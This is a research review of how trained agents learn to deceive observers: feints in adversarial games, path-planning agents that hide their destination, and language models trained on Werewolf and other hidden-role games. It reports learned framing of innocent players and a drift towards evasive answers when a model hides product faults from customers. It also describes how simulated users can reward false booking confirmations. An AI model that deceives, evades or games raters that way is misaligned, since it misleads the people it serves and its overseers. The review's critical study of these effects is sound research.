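Most of the attacks on robots confuse the victim rather than deceive it, since no belief about the blocker would make it sensible for the runner to fall over. The Go attack is closer to deception. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only a move before it lost the ring. Neglecting the ring would have been reasonable if the ring had been safe, and the attacker won because KataGo evaluated it wrongly. But both players in Go see the whole board, so the attacker hid none of its stones. The attack counts as deception only if leading an opponent into a position it will evaluate wrongly is enough.

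Simple Push offers a better opportunity for a feint. The game has two landmarks, and only the defender knows which is the real target. The other player, the aggressor, has to guess from the defender's behaviour. An attacker playing the defender earned almost twice as much reward as the ordinary defender, while one playing the aggressor gained little. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the defender could use its movements to fool the aggressor.

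Their other results cast doubt on that explanation. The attack failed when movement was the defender's only means of influence, but succeeded after the researchers added a channel through which the players could send each other one of 50 symbols. The symbols had no effect on the rules or the score, but they may have given the aggressor a false idea of the target or simply disrupted its network. The scores aren't enough to tell which happened. Counting how often the aggressor went to the wrong landmark would help, because a deceived player should head for the decoy, while a confused one might go anywhere.

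Some of the findings about exploitation probably apply to deception too. Training rewards a successful feint as much as a confusing posture, so an agent trained against a frozen victim could learn either. A victim that retrains against a feint should also learn to resist it, as the runner and KataGo learned to resist the attacks they had faced.

The win rates of these attacks are a poorer guide to how deception would fare, because a confusing posture depends on a defect in a particular network, while a feint can work on any opponent that treats movement as a sign of intention. Deception may therefore transfer to unseen opponents better than these attacks did. But an adapting opponent may also counter it more easily, since a player that notices the feints can stop trusting the signal, as the sophisticated defenders did in the landing game.

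## Agents rewarded for misleading an observer in simulated worlds

In Simple Push, the attacker's score could not show whether the other player had formed a false belief or was simply confused. Other researchers avoid this problem by building observers that output explicit beliefs, such as a probability for each place an agent might be heading. They then design or reward the agent to make those estimates wrong, and measure the error. The result depends heavily on the observer, because one that trains alongside the agent, or after it, may stop making mistakes that a scripted observer would repeat.

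### Hiding a destination from a scripted observer

An agent crossing a map may want to conceal which of several destinations it is heading for. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for this called the ambiguity model. It assumes that the observer considers a destination less likely the more distance the agent would have wasted if it were going there. If all destinations were equally likely at the start, the probability of each is proportional to exp(−w), where w is the wasted distance. If a path has wasted 0 steps on the way to A, 1 on the way to B and 4 on the way to C, the observer gives them probabilities of 72, 27 and 1 per cent.

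At each step, the agent considers only moves that make progress towards its real destination. It picks the one that leaves the observer's probabilities spread most evenly across the possible destinations, ignoring any decoy that has become implausible.

To measure deception, Liu and colleagues subtracted the probability of the real destination from that of the most likely decoy and averaged the result over the path. The average was −0.24 for an honest agent and −0.16 for the ambiguity model. Both numbers are negative, so the observer still favoured the real destination on average. The ambiguity model mostly made the observer less certain and only sometimes gave it a false belief.

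Liu and colleagues also showed partial routes to 69 people and warned them that the agent might be hiding its destination. The deception worked better with five possible destinations than with three. With three destinations and three quarters of the route visible, people did better against the ambiguity model than against the honest agent, by less than three percentage points.

Lewis and Miller (2023) found in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains* that the ambiguity model works poorly when the agent has to learn the map by trial and error. The model trains only on honest routes to each destination, so it learns little about the places a deceptive route passes through. Their own agent, DEAM, follows the deceptive rule during training as well.

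In tests, the agents faced a simulated pirate that tried to reach the real destination first. The pirate used a scripted rule to infer the most likely destination and took the shortest route to it. It caught DEAM in 54.0 per cent of runs and the honest agent in 64.5 per cent. A version of the ambiguity model with full knowledge of the map did almost as well as DEAM, getting caught in 57.1 per cent of runs. The trial-and-error version of the model did worse than the honest agent, getting caught in 79.5 per cent.

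Lewis and Miller had expected a larger advantage over the honest agent, and traced the shortfall to detours that added more steps to the agent's journey than to the pirate's. Some detours lowered the pirate's confidence in the real destination without changing its first choice. If its estimate falls from 90 to 60 per cent, for example, the pirate keeps going the same way. This often happened near the end of a journey, when the pirate was already confident. Other detours convinced the pirate that a decoy was real, but the decoy lay on its way to the real destination. A measure based only on beliefs would count both kinds of detour as progress.

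### A bonus for changing what other players believe

The ambiguity model relies on a formula for the observer's beliefs. Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, trained agents to estimate those beliefs instead. Their game, Rescue the General, has six players in its main version. Four blue players know the direction of a general and must work together to drag him to the edge of the map, since one player cannot move him alone. A red player has to find the general and shoot him, while a green player collects wood. Only the red player can see other players' roles. Players cannot talk, unlike in the hidden-role games that language models play, so they can mislead each other only by moving and shooting.

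The red player earns a bonus of −log(ρ) for each action, where:

ρ = π_red(a | h) / [sum over roles z of π_z(a | h) × P(z)]

π_z(a | h) is the probability that a player with role z would take action a, given what the observer thinks that player has seen. P(z) is the observer's current probability for role z. An observer that updates by Bayes' rule would multiply its belief that the player is red by ρ, so the bonus is positive when an action lowers that belief and negative when it raises it.

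For example, suppose a blue observer thinks another player is red with probability 20 per cent, green with 20 per cent and blue with 60 per cent. The player walks towards a tree, which a green player would do half the time and the others a tenth of the time. Then ρ is 0.56, the observer's belief in red falls to 11 per cent, and the bonus is 0.59. If the player instead fires a shot that red would take half the time and the others 5 per cent of the time, the belief rises to 71 per cent and the red player loses 1.27. (These numbers are original.)

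The red player cannot see what the others believe, so a second neural network learns to predict it. For each other player, the network estimates which role that player thinks the agent has, and what that player would expect the agent to do in each role. It learns from the other players' actual predictions during training, after which Aitchison and colleagues discard it. The finished agent acts only on what it can see.

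All the players learned at the same time. Red received the bonus in four training runs and not in four others. By the end, blue players gave the true roles an average probability of 0.617 when red had the bonus and 0.707 when it did not. A player who knew only how many players have each role would give 0.659. Aitchison and colleagues conclude that the deception left blue worse informed than if it had observed nothing, but the margins of error are 0.08 and 0.07, so both results are also compatible with 0.659.

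The effect on winning was small. Against a mixture of opponents from all eight runs, red's average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21, on a scale from −10 to 10. Given the game's payoffs, red still lost at least 81 per cent of its games. This score combines results against familiar and unfamiliar opponents, so it doesn't show how well the deception worked against unfamiliar ones.

Without the bonus, red did not learn to deceive, even though it was trained to win. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that deception was either less valuable than they expected or too hard to discover. Posing as a woodcutter takes a long sequence of actions, unlike a bluff in poker, which takes only one. The green player did learn to disguise its role without any bonus. They suspect that red's habit of posing as green made blue hostile to green players.

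### A robber and a police officer that learn together

Mareddy and Maity (2025), in *Learning Deceptive Strategies in Adversarial Settings*, also trained both sides at once. A robber on a 7 × 7 grid heads for one of several exits, and only the robber knows which. At each step, a police officer sends one unit to an exit. The robber earns a reward for reaching its exit and loses reward for the time it takes and for units recently sent to that exit.

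The study measured deception as the share of police units that went to the wrong exits. The table gives this share for three robbers against the trained officer. The "decoy-first" robber is scripted to visit one false exit before heading for the real one.

| Setting | Learned robber | Shortest route | Decoy-first robber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two exits | 28.57% | 28.57% | 34.00% |
| Two exits, obstacles | 28.57% | 32.00% | 36.00% |
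| Four exits | 44.44% | 57.14% | 66.00% |
| Four exits, obstacles | 78.23% | 57.14% | 80.50% |
| Changing exits | 40.34% | 53.12% | 64.00% |
| Changing exits, obstacles | 72.25% | 52.76% | 60.22% |

Mareddy and Maity present the results as evidence of learned deception, but the learned robber misdirected more units than the shortest-route robber in only two of the six settings. Those two settings had obstacles, and the robbers that had not learned often crashed into them, which cut their journeys short. In the settings without obstacles, the learned robber never did better than a robber that made no attempt to deceive.

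The share of misdirected units is also an imperfect measure of the robber's success, because every extra step gives the officer another unit. A robber that takes 8 steps and misdirects a quarter of the units meets 6 at its exit, while one that takes 14 steps and misdirects half meets 7. The learned robber may therefore have been right to give up some misdirection for a shorter route.

The officer trained together with the robber, but its reward limited how well it could adapt. It was rewarded mainly for sending units to the exits that the robber had just moved towards, and the reward did not depend on which exit was real. The officer could therefore learn to track the robber's movements, but its reward was no lower when a feint fooled it. Mareddy and Maity did not train a new officer against the finished robber, so their study does not show how exploitable the robber's policy is.

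### Training against a model of the observer

A developer who doesn't know what the future opponent will be like can train the agent against a stand-in. Shymanski, Nivison and Sen (2026), in *Surrogate-Augmented Deception in Reinforcement Learning (SAD-RL)*, used a decision tree, a simple model that predicts the agent's next move from a short series of yes-or-no questions about its situation. After each episode, they fitted the tree to some of the agent's moves and tested it on others. The agent's reward at the end of the episode was:

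[(1 − λ) × task result + λ × (1 − 2A)] × (steps remaining)

A is the share of moves that the tree predicted correctly, and λ sets how much the agent gains from being unpredictable. In one game, the agent crosses a grid while an opponent puts obstacles in its way. In the other, a "minnow" has to get past a "shark" to the far side of an arena. Values of λ between 0.5 and 0.8 gave the best balance between success and unpredictability, while higher values made the agents erratic. Adding random noise to an ordinary agent's moves did not make it as hard to predict as the trained agents, so the trained agents were doing more than acting at random.

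However, an agent can be hard to predict without creating a false belief. The shark always heads straight for the minnow's current position and predicts nothing. One minnow learned to approach the shark and then curve away, which Shymanski and colleagues describe as baiting. This exploits the shark's pursuit rule, but it can't mislead the shark about the minnow's plans, because the shark has no beliefs about them.

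The opponents in both games followed fixed rules. *SARL*, a 2026 workshop paper by Shymanski and Sen, tests agents on the grid against an opponent that keeps learning. Every 10 episodes, the opponent refits its decision tree to the agent's latest 500 moves. It tries to block the move it expects next. The table shows how often agents reached their goal in the last 100 of 750 training episodes and the last 100 of 1,000 test episodes, averaged over five training runs.

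| What the reward favoured | Success in training | Success in test | Moves predicted in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictability only | 56.6% | 12.6% | 77.0% |
| Unpredictability 80%, task 20% | 94.0% | 21.2% | 76.9% |
| Unpredictability 50%, task 50% | 97.8% | 27.8% | 70.3% |
| Task only | 98.8% | 18.0% | 80.6% |
| Predictability 50%, task 50% | 98.2% | 24.2% | 72.7% |
| Predictability 80%, task 20% | 45.0% | 9.2% | 78.3% |
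| Predictability only | 6.6% | 0.8% | 83.9% |

Every agent did much worse in the test, including those that had trained to resist prediction. A moderate reward for unpredictability seemed to help a little, but so did a moderate reward for predictability, and the confidence intervals overlap. Any benefit may therefore have little to do with deception. During training, the agent with the 50 per cent unpredictability reward was no harder to predict than the agent that trained on the task alone. The tree predicted 46.8 per cent of the first agent's moves and 46.2 per cent of the second's.

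The drop in success does not come entirely from the opponent's learning. The agents explored at random during training but not in the test, so they were easier to predict in the test. The test opponent also seems to have placed obstacles more often, because the paper describes a later experiment as matching the rates. The test did not include a comparison with an arbitrary fixed policy, which would also become easier to predict as the opponent collected more data.

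Shymanski and Sen conclude that robustness depends on how retraining proceeds as well as on the agent's reward. Their evidence is that a moderate rise in the opponent's accuracy sharply reduced the agent's success in some cases and made little difference in others. They suggest that a correct prediction does the most harm at critical points, such as a bottleneck near the goal. But they used the same retraining schedule throughout the main experiment, so they did not test the effect of changing it.

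### Deceptive routes against an observer that keeps learning

In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on the navigation methods described earlier. Their observer is a neural network first trained on honest routes. For each of 400 journeys by one agent, it receives about the first half of the route and predicts which of five destinations the agent is heading for. After each journey, it updates on the full route and the true destination.

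The ambiguity model deceived the observer well at first, because the observer had seen only honest routes. But the model's routes hardly changed, and the observer learned to recognise them. DEAM also lost its advantage. An agent that updated its policy after every journey to counter the observer's latest prediction lost its advantage too, because the observer's predictions had changed by the next journey.

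Cao and colleagues' method, DeMP, makes the same update after each journey but also adjusts its starting policy every two journeys, according to how well the updated policy did. Throughout the 400 journeys, the observer gave the true destination a lower probability with DeMP than with the other methods. In a pirate game like that of Lewis and Miller, all the agents were caught more often as the observer gained experience, but the capture rate rose most slowly for the DeMP agent.

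Cao and colleagues argue that DeMP succeeds by anticipating how the observer will learn, but the update they use omits the mathematical term to which they attribute this anticipation. DeMP's routes also became much more varied than those of the agent that only reacted, which may explain much of its success. The paper is unclear about whether the destination changed within each series of journeys. If it stayed the same, the observer could have learned to name it every time without inferring anything from the route.

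An agent can learn to conceal information without predicting what an observer will do. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, trained an agent with no observer present. The agent maximises its ordinary reward minus a multiple of the mutual information between its actions and its goal, which measures how much its actions reveal about the goal. An agent that always turns left for one goal and right for another reveals its goal at the turn, but it reveals nothing while following a corridor it would take for either goal. When the mutual information is zero, an observer that sees the actions can guess the goal no better than chance, however long it studies them. In two simple games, a second agent that had to infer the goal earned less against agents trained this way.

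Equilibrium bluffing gives the same protection in poker. But if an agent uses a roundabout route for only one destination, an observer that has seen that route often enough will recognise it.

### How the observers and the costs differ

| Study | How the observer infers | When it learns | What deceiving costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Efficiency of the path | Never | Longer routes |
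| Lewis and Miller | Efficiency of the path | Never | Time for the pirate to catch up |
| Aitchison and colleagues | Neural network | Alongside the agent | Moves that may not help red win |
| Mareddy and Maity | Neural network rewarded for tracking movement | Alongside the agent | One more police unit per step |
| Shymanski and colleagues | Decision tree | After each training episode | Lower success if λ is too high |
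| Shymanski and Sen | Decision tree | Every 10 episodes, including in the test | Lower success if the weight is too high |
| Cao and colleagues | Neural network | After each journey | Slightly longer routes |

None of these studies varied only how often the observer updates. The closest is a smaller experiment in which Shymanski and Sen varied how many splits the opponent's decision tree could have. Simpler trees favoured agents trained to be unpredictable, while more complex trees favoured agents trained to be predictable. Success against a weak observer may therefore not carry over to a more capable one, even if both update equally often.

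The deceptive routes also varied widely in length. DEAM's were about 1.1 times as long as the shortest route. Another method tested by Liu and colleagues favours moves that make little sense for any destination. It was more deceptive than the ambiguity model, but its routes were sometimes more than four times as long as the shortest one. An agent with a fixed policy keeps taking longer routes after the observer has learned to recognise them, and could then do worse than an agent that goes straight to its destination.

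## Language models trained on bluffing and hidden-role games

The agents in the simulated worlds could mislead an observer only by moving. Language models can also make claims, accuse other players and answer questions, so they have more ways to deceive and their opponents have more to check. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on games with secret roles, always against the same frozen opponent, and then tested it against a model it had not played during training. Its gains carried over to the new opponent when it played the side that searches for hidden players, but not when it played the side that hides.

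### One learner and one frozen opponent

In all of these games, one or two players secretly form one side, and the other three or four try to identify them. For training, He and colleagues used three games. In Werewolves, two werewolves kill a player each night, and each day the survivors talk and vote on whom to execute. One of the four villagers is a Seer, who can check one player's identity each night. In Undercover, two players have a slightly different secret word from everyone else, and all players describe their words without naming them. In Insider, one player secretly knows the word the others are trying to guess.

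Three other games appeared only in tests. The spy in Spyfall does not know the location that the other players are discussing. The two spies in Resistance can secretly sabotage missions. In Chameleon, one player does not know the secret word, but can still win by naming it after being caught.

The learner was Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. It first learned to imitate three stronger models from their turns in 292 games they had won against a range of opponents. During the reinforcement learning that followed, the learner took one seat, frozen copies of the imitation-trained model played its teammates, and a frozen copy of Google's Gemma-3-27B played the other team. The reward depended only on who won, apart from a penalty for moves the game could not parse.

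Each starting deal was played eight times, and the learner compared the results:

advantage = (reward − average of the eight) / (standard deviation of the eight)

Training makes the learner's turns in a game more likely if the game's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If the learner wins six of the eight games, each win has an advantage of 0.58 and each loss has an advantage of −1.73. Every turn in a game gets the same credit, so a lie that fooled nobody is still reinforced if the team wins.

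In the tests, the learner controlled a whole team. The table shows the percentage of games it won, and each figure is based on 360 games. The unseen opponent is Qwen3.8-27B, a newer and larger model than the learner.

| Learner's side and opponent | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 updates | After 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, against Gemma | 26.1 | 44.4 | 61.1 | 66.4 |
| Majority, against Qwen3.8 | 30.8 | 40.8 | 57.2 | 54.2 |
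| Hidden, against Gemma | 45.8 | 51.9 | 74.4 | 63.9 |
| Hidden, against Qwen3.8 | 26.7 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 35.6 |

Over the first 180 updates, the majority side gained about 16 points against each opponent. The hidden side gained 22.5 points against Gemma but none against Qwen3.8.

Imitation had helped the hidden side more against Qwen3.8 (10.8 points) than against Gemma (6.1 points). The learner had imitated winning games against nine different models, so the variety of opponents may have helped. But imitation also made the learner more coherent, which should help against any opponent.

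### From false statements to false accusations

He and colleagues measured deception separately from winning. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, read each game with all the secret roles visible and labelled the learner's speeches. The researchers did not tell it which stage of training the speeches came from, and they discarded any label whose supporting quotation did not appear in the speech. They also checked 40 labels by hand and agreed with all 16 that concerned framing or white lies.

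Framing means accusing a player the speaker knows to be innocent. The hidden side did this in 22 per cent of its speeches after imitation, 34 per cent after 180 updates and 40 per cent after 240. Statements it knew to be false fell from 13 to 8 and then 7 per cent. White lies, such as feigned agreement, fell from 10 to 6 and then 3 per cent.

False statements fell in the other games but not in Undercover. After 180 updates, hidden players in Undercover copied the other side's description of its word in half of their speeches. The labelling rules count this as a falsehood because the players are describing the other side's word as their own.

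He and colleagues suggest that the learner came to prefer accusations that other players cannot refute from the record of the game. The real Seer can contradict a werewolf that claims to be the Seer, but a werewolf that calls an innocent player suspicious sounds like a villager making an honest mistake. A false accusation resembles a poker bluff in that honest players make the same move.

The learner also began to repeat other players almost word for word. Hidden players copied an opponent in 2 per cent of speeches after imitation training, 45 per cent after 120 updates and 3 per cent after 240. In one game of Chameleon, the learner repeated one player's clue, "wool", and then a different player's accusation against someone else. The group voted out the accused player, who was innocent. Majority players copied too, but mostly from their own teammates. In one game of Werewolves, three villagers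 repeated most of their Seer's speech, and one of them repeated a sentence about herself without changing it from the third person.

Gemma, a second language model that scored how believable the players were, gave an average of 5.2 out of 10 to players it criticised for copying and 6.7 to the others. Its scores evidently did not penalise copying enough to stop it from spreading during the first 120 updates.

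These labels record attempts to deceive, not whether other players believed an accusation or changed their votes because of it. In the figures for 240 updates, framing became more common while the hidden side's win rate against Gemma fell from 74.4 to 63.9 per cent, so the rate of deception and its benefit need separate measurements.

### Damage from longer training

Between updates 180 and 240, the learner's win rate against Gemma rose from 81.1 to 85.6 per cent on the three training games but fell from 54.4 to 44.7 per cent on the three games it had not trained on. Gemma was the opponent throughout, so the learner was overfitting to the games rather than to the opponent.

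The hidden side won 38 fewer of its 360 games against Gemma after the extra training. It won 25 fewer in Resistance and 18 fewer in Chameleon, but five more across the other four games (original calculation). The Resistance spies sabotaged only 60 per cent of missions, down from 98 per cent. Chameleons that were caught named the secret word 37 per cent of the time, down from 92 per cent. One began talking about cheese and then guessed "moo", its own clue. These players had mostly stopped making the moves needed to win, so their failures are little evidence of whether their lies had become less convincing.

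The damage occurred at different times in different runs. When He and colleagues repeated the main run, performance on the unfamiliar games peaked at 51.4 per cent after 60 updates and had fallen to 38.1 per cent by 180. Ten further runs with half as many games per update averaged 45.8 per cent after 240 updates, still above the 39.7 per cent from imitation alone.

### A change in dishonesty outside the games

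He and colleagues also tested the learner on AI-LieDar, in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news from a person, such as a faulty zip on a product it is selling. Another language model played the person, as in training with simulated users, and judged the answers.

| Response (% of dialogues) | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 updates | After 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 15.5 | 26.2 | 20.8 | 23.9 |
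| Concealing or evasive | 22.4 | 27.2 | 39.1 | 45.3 |
| Outright false | 62.1 | 46.6 | 40.1 | 30.8 |

Reinforcement learning made outright falsehoods less common, but the model became more evasive rather than more truthful. If misleading omissions count as deception, the overall rate hardly changed. A similar shift occurred in the games, where the learner moved from making statements that could be disproved to making unfalsifiable accusations. The games did not reward evasiveness towards customers, so it seems to have carried over from play.

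### Other explanations for the flat 37.5 per cent

He and colleagues conclude that the learned deception adapted to the training opponent. That is plausible, but their experiment doesn't rule out several other explanations.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between opponents. With 360 games before and after, the margin of error on each change is about 7 points (original calculation, treating the games as independent). A modest improvement against Qwen3.8 could have gone unnoticed, but a 22.5-point improvement could not.

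Qwen3.8 may simply be harder to hide from. The untrained learner won 45.8 per cent of games as the hidden side against Gemma, but only 26.7 per cent against Qwen3.8. As the majority, it did slightly better against Qwen3.8. The hidden side therefore faced a much harder test than the majority side. A small model may not improve much against a strong detector, whichever opponent it trains with.

The hidden side also depends more on its opponents than the majority does, because it usually needs them to make a mistake. Majority players outnumber the hidden side, so they can often win by agreeing on whom to vote out. After 180 updates, all the villagers voted for the same werewolf on the first day in 37 of 60 games against Gemma, and they won 36 of those. Their teammates in the tests were copies of themselves, which makes agreement easier. The majority's gains could therefore carry over better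 even if neither side had overfitted to Gemma's beliefs.

Much of the hidden side's success against Gemma came from working out the secret word from Gemma's clues rather than from deception. The learner won 58 of 60 games as the Chameleon, and when it was caught, it usually still won by guessing the word. An opponent that gave subtler clues would prevent this even if it detected no lies.

Copying is another possible cause, since Qwen3.8 might have detected it where Gemma did not. But hidden players had almost stopped copying by 240 updates, and they still won only 35.6 per cent of games against Qwen3.8. This is weak evidence against copying as the cause, because the damage in Resistance and Chameleon could have cancelled out any benefit from copying less.

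The figures for each side average results across all six games, so they could also hide opposite changes. If a model got better at playing the werewolf but worse at playing the spy, the average could stay the same.

Finally, He and colleagues chose the version with 180 updates because it had done best on the unfamiliar games against Gemma, which favours the Gemma result. With 240 updates, the hidden side's gain over imitation was 12.0 points against Gemma and −1.9 against Qwen3.8, a gap of 13.9 points compared with 22.5 for the chosen version. The comparison also comes from a single training run.

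The unseen opponent was also fixed, so this was the mildest of the three tests of transfer. Nobody trained a new opponent against the finished learner, and no people played. An adapting opponent might learn to distrust players whose accusations are often wrong, or it might find that honest players are wrong just as often. He and colleagues suggest training against a more varied pool of opponents, much as population methods do for other game-playing agents.

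### Other models trained against fixed opponents

In *AgentJet*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found that werewolves gained more than villagers. They trained small Qwen models on a nine-player version of the game against a frozen Qwen3-235B, a much larger model. A 14-billion-parameter model improved from 40.9 to 64.7 per cent as the werewolves and from 23.9 to 41.6 per cent as the whole village side. Before training, a werewolf that had been voted out would confess, but afterwards it kept up the pretence and protected its partners. Werewolves also cast suspicion on the Seer and other villagers with special powers, which resembles the framing that He and colleagues measured.

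The werewolves were tested against the same frozen model, so the experiment shows how well they can learn to beat one opponent but not whether the skill transfers. Fu and colleagues also trained a separate model for each of the three werewolves, which raised the final win rate slightly, to 66.5 per cent. They argue that werewolves who share one model talk alike, which experienced villagers can exploit. The frozen villagers could not learn from one game to the next, so an adapting opponent would test that idea better.

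Zhang, Zhai and colleagues had less success when they rewarded only wins in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026). Their learner took one seat in each of six hidden-role games, and fixed pretrained models took the other seats. In one version of Werewolf, the average reward peaked at 0.88 but finished at 0.38. It rose from 0.23 to 0.39 in Avalon, a relative of Resistance in which one good player, Merlin, knows who the evil players are. Fu and colleagues and He and colleagues did improve their models with rewards based on winning. The earlier imitation stage may have helped He and colleagues, whose learner was already winning more than half its training games when reinforcement learning began.

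With winning as the only reward, the learner improved most clearly when it always played Avalon's Assassin, who can rescue a lost game for the evil side by identifying Merlin. After training, the learner said little during the discussions and concentrated on that final guess. It succeeded more by identifying Merlin than by deceiving the other players.

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues came closer to measuring deception by studying the Minion, a player in One Night Werewolf who knows who the werewolf is and wins if the werewolf escapes. They rewarded the Minion for getting other players to vote for an innocent player of its choice. The share of votes that went to this target rose by 28.7 points for a DeepSeek model and by 11.8 points for a Qwen2.5 model, while three other models gained between 2 and 6 points. The Minion knew its target was innocent, and the votes suggest other players believed the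 accusation. These figures come from the training games, so they don't show how well the models would deceive new opponents.

Their Avalon experiment on team votes used a more careful measure of influence. The other players voted once before reading the learner's message and again afterwards, so the change in their votes shows the message's effect. All five learners improved by 11 to 21 points at moving the result in their favor. However, the experiment does not separate honest persuasion from deception.

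The side that detects was tested against unseen opponents. A model trained to play all the good roles in nine-player Werewolf won between 72 and 96 per cent of its games against nine different models playing the wolves. There is no matching result for the untrained model against the same nine. In a separate comparison, though, untrained models won only 12 to 37 per cent of Werewolf games on the good side, so much of the improvement probably transferred. This agrees with the majority-side result of He and colleagues. The training rewarded influence over votes and correct guesses about roles, not just wins.

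People who rated transcripts of the games gave the trained model's play 2.52 out of 5 overall, compared with 1.43 for the untrained model. The raters knew every player's role and did not play themselves, so their ratings do not show whether the model could deceive or detect a human player.

### Is self-play better than a fixed opponent?

If a model learns narrow tricks against a fixed opponent, it might learn something more general by playing against itself. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SPIRAL*, using noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. In self-play, one model played both sides and kept learning. In the comparison runs, it played against an opponent that moved at random, a frozen Mistral model or a frozen Gemini model.

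Training against an opponent that moved at random failed. When the learner trained against Gemini, its win rate rose from zero after 16 updates to 37.5 per cent after 128 and 62.5 per cent after 384, but its scores on other games and on reasoning tests improved less than with self-play. Liu, Yu and colleagues take the rising win rate as a sign that the learner was exploiting Gemini's fixed habits. But real improvement would also raise the win rate, so the smaller gains on other games and reasoning tests are better evidence of exploitation. The self-play model won about half its games against its own recent versions throughout training, as it would whether or not it was improving.

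Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, also found self-play best. Their method, SCO-PAL, plays 1,000 rounds of each of six games, including Kuhn poker and Liar's Dice, and calculates how often each move in each situation led to a win. The model then learns to prefer moves that won more than half the time. They compared training against a random player, search programs of six different strengths, and the model itself. Self-play gave the best average result in tests against a random player, the strongest search program, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It did so even though models in other runs had trained against the random player or the strongest search program, which gave them an advantage in those tests.

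The method that Zhang, Ye and colleagues call self-play is closer to training against a fixed opponent of equal strength. In their main experiment, both copies of the model stayed unchanged while they played, and learning began only after the games. The researchers attribute self-play's advantage to its data. Evenly matched players produced a wider range of moves and a better balance of good and bad ones, whereas the model won only 5 per cent of games against the strongest search program. Duplicating the data from a weaker search program did not produce equally good results. When the researchers repeated the cycle of play and learning, the results improved at first but slipped in the third round.

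He and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Their self-play model, which controlled both teams, collapsed after about 90 updates, when its answers began running to the length limit. Restarting it did not help. Training a learner in one seat against Gemma stayed stable and produced the best results. A learner that controlled a whole team against Gemma did equally well on the training games, at about 80 per cent, but reached only about 47 per cent on unfamiliar games, compared with 54.4 per cent for the single-seat learner.

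In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3-4B model through self-play, with the one model playing every role in Werewolf. The werewolves' win rate rose from about 55 to 72 per cent. Their test method pits the trained model against the original, so this win rate appears to have been measured against a frozen and probably weaker opponent.

| Study | Opponent in training | Opponent in testing | Main measure |
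|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Frozen Gemma, or itself while learning | Gemma; also Qwen3.8 for the main run | Wins in hidden-role games |
| Fu and colleagues | Frozen Qwen3-235B | The same model | Wins in Werewolf |
| Zhang, Zhai and colleagues | Fixed pretrained models | Nine other models, for the good side only | Wins, guesses about roles, votes |
| Liu, Yu and colleagues | Fixed players, or itself while learning | Gemini models and other trained models | Reasoning tests and wins in other games |
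| Zhang, Ye and colleagues | Random player, search programs, or a frozen copy | Random player, search program, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Average wins in six games |
| Jiang and colleagues | Itself while learning | Apparently the original model | Werewolf wins |

The results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the fixed opponents differed in strength relative to the learner. Gemma was much stronger than the untrained Qwen3-4B, but after imitation the learner already won 56.7 per cent of the training games against it, the kind of even match that Zhang, Ye and colleagues found most useful. In *SPIRAL*, by contrast, Gemini at first beat the learner every time.

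He and colleagues' training method depends heavily on an even match, because the learner gains nothing from eight identical results. If the learner had a 57 per cent chance of winning each deal, about one in 80 sets of eight games would have identical results. If it had a 5 per cent chance, about two thirds would (original calculation).

The collapse of self-play may also reflect a technical problem rather than what self-play teaches. After 40 updates, the self-play model of He and colleagues won 68.6 per cent of the training games against Gemma, which it had never met in training, while the model trained against Gemma had reached 68.1 per cent. Self-play in *SPIRAL* also collapsed, in a different way, when Liu, Yu and colleagues removed one part of their training method as a test. The model stopped writing out its reasoning, and its mathematics score fell from 35 to 12 per cent. The missing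 part compares each result with the recent average for the same role in the same game. In Kuhn poker, for example, the first player loses slightly on average even with perfect play, so a small loss from that seat shouldn't count as a mistake.

He and colleagues also scored the two teams separately, but their model still failed. Longer games with more players may need other safeguards. Jiang and colleagues first trained their model to imitate expert human play, then withheld credit from speeches that another model judged poor, and stopped training when the text deteriorated. They report that training easily failed without these measures.

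The choice of test also matters. He and colleagues compared self-play with the other methods in games against Gemma, and this test favours models that trained against it. They did not report how the self-play model did against Qwen3.8. *SPIRAL* mainly tests whether games improve reasoning in subjects such as mathematics, where a trick that works only on Gemini is useless. Training against a fixed opponent could therefore be better for winning one game but worse for learning general skills.

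None of these comparisons shows which method produces deception that transfers better. Jiang and colleagues come closest, finding that werewolves who survived to the end had concealed their identity in 59 per cent of interactions, compared with 35 per cent for those eliminated earlier, and had manipulated votes in 43 per cent, against 26 per cent. But this compares surviving werewolves with eliminated ones, not the model before and after training, and a werewolf that nobody suspects may also find it easier to conceal its identity.

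The studies that include bluffing games report wins but don't count bluffs. Zhang, Ye and colleagues' method averaged 42.5 per cent in Kuhn poker, below the 49.0 per cent from imitating winning games, but it did slightly better than imitation in Liar's Dice. The model trained on all three games in *SPIRAL* improved from 49.6 to 84.0 per cent against Gemini in a new game called Truth and Deception. However, a model trained only on noughts and crosses, which has no hidden information or bluffing, reached 79.9 per cent in the same game, so most of the improvement probably did not come from learning to deceive.

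## Language models trained on simulated users

Training a language model for customer service, sales or advice often involves a fixed opponent, though not one whose goal is to beat the model, as in hidden-role games. Real people are slow and expensive to practise with, so developers have another language model play the customer and, in many cases, rate the conversation too.

The developer may want the learner to help this simulated user, but training strengthens whatever gets a high rating. If a false answer is rated higher than an honest one, the simulated user is in effect an opponent with a weakness. It is also fixed, because its weights and instructions usually stay the same throughout training and it keeps no memory between conversations. A real traveller who is falsely told that a booking is confirmed will find out at the airport, complain, and perhaps warn other people. The simulated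 conversation ends before any of this can happen, so the false confirmation keeps its full reward.

### A negotiator that feigned interest

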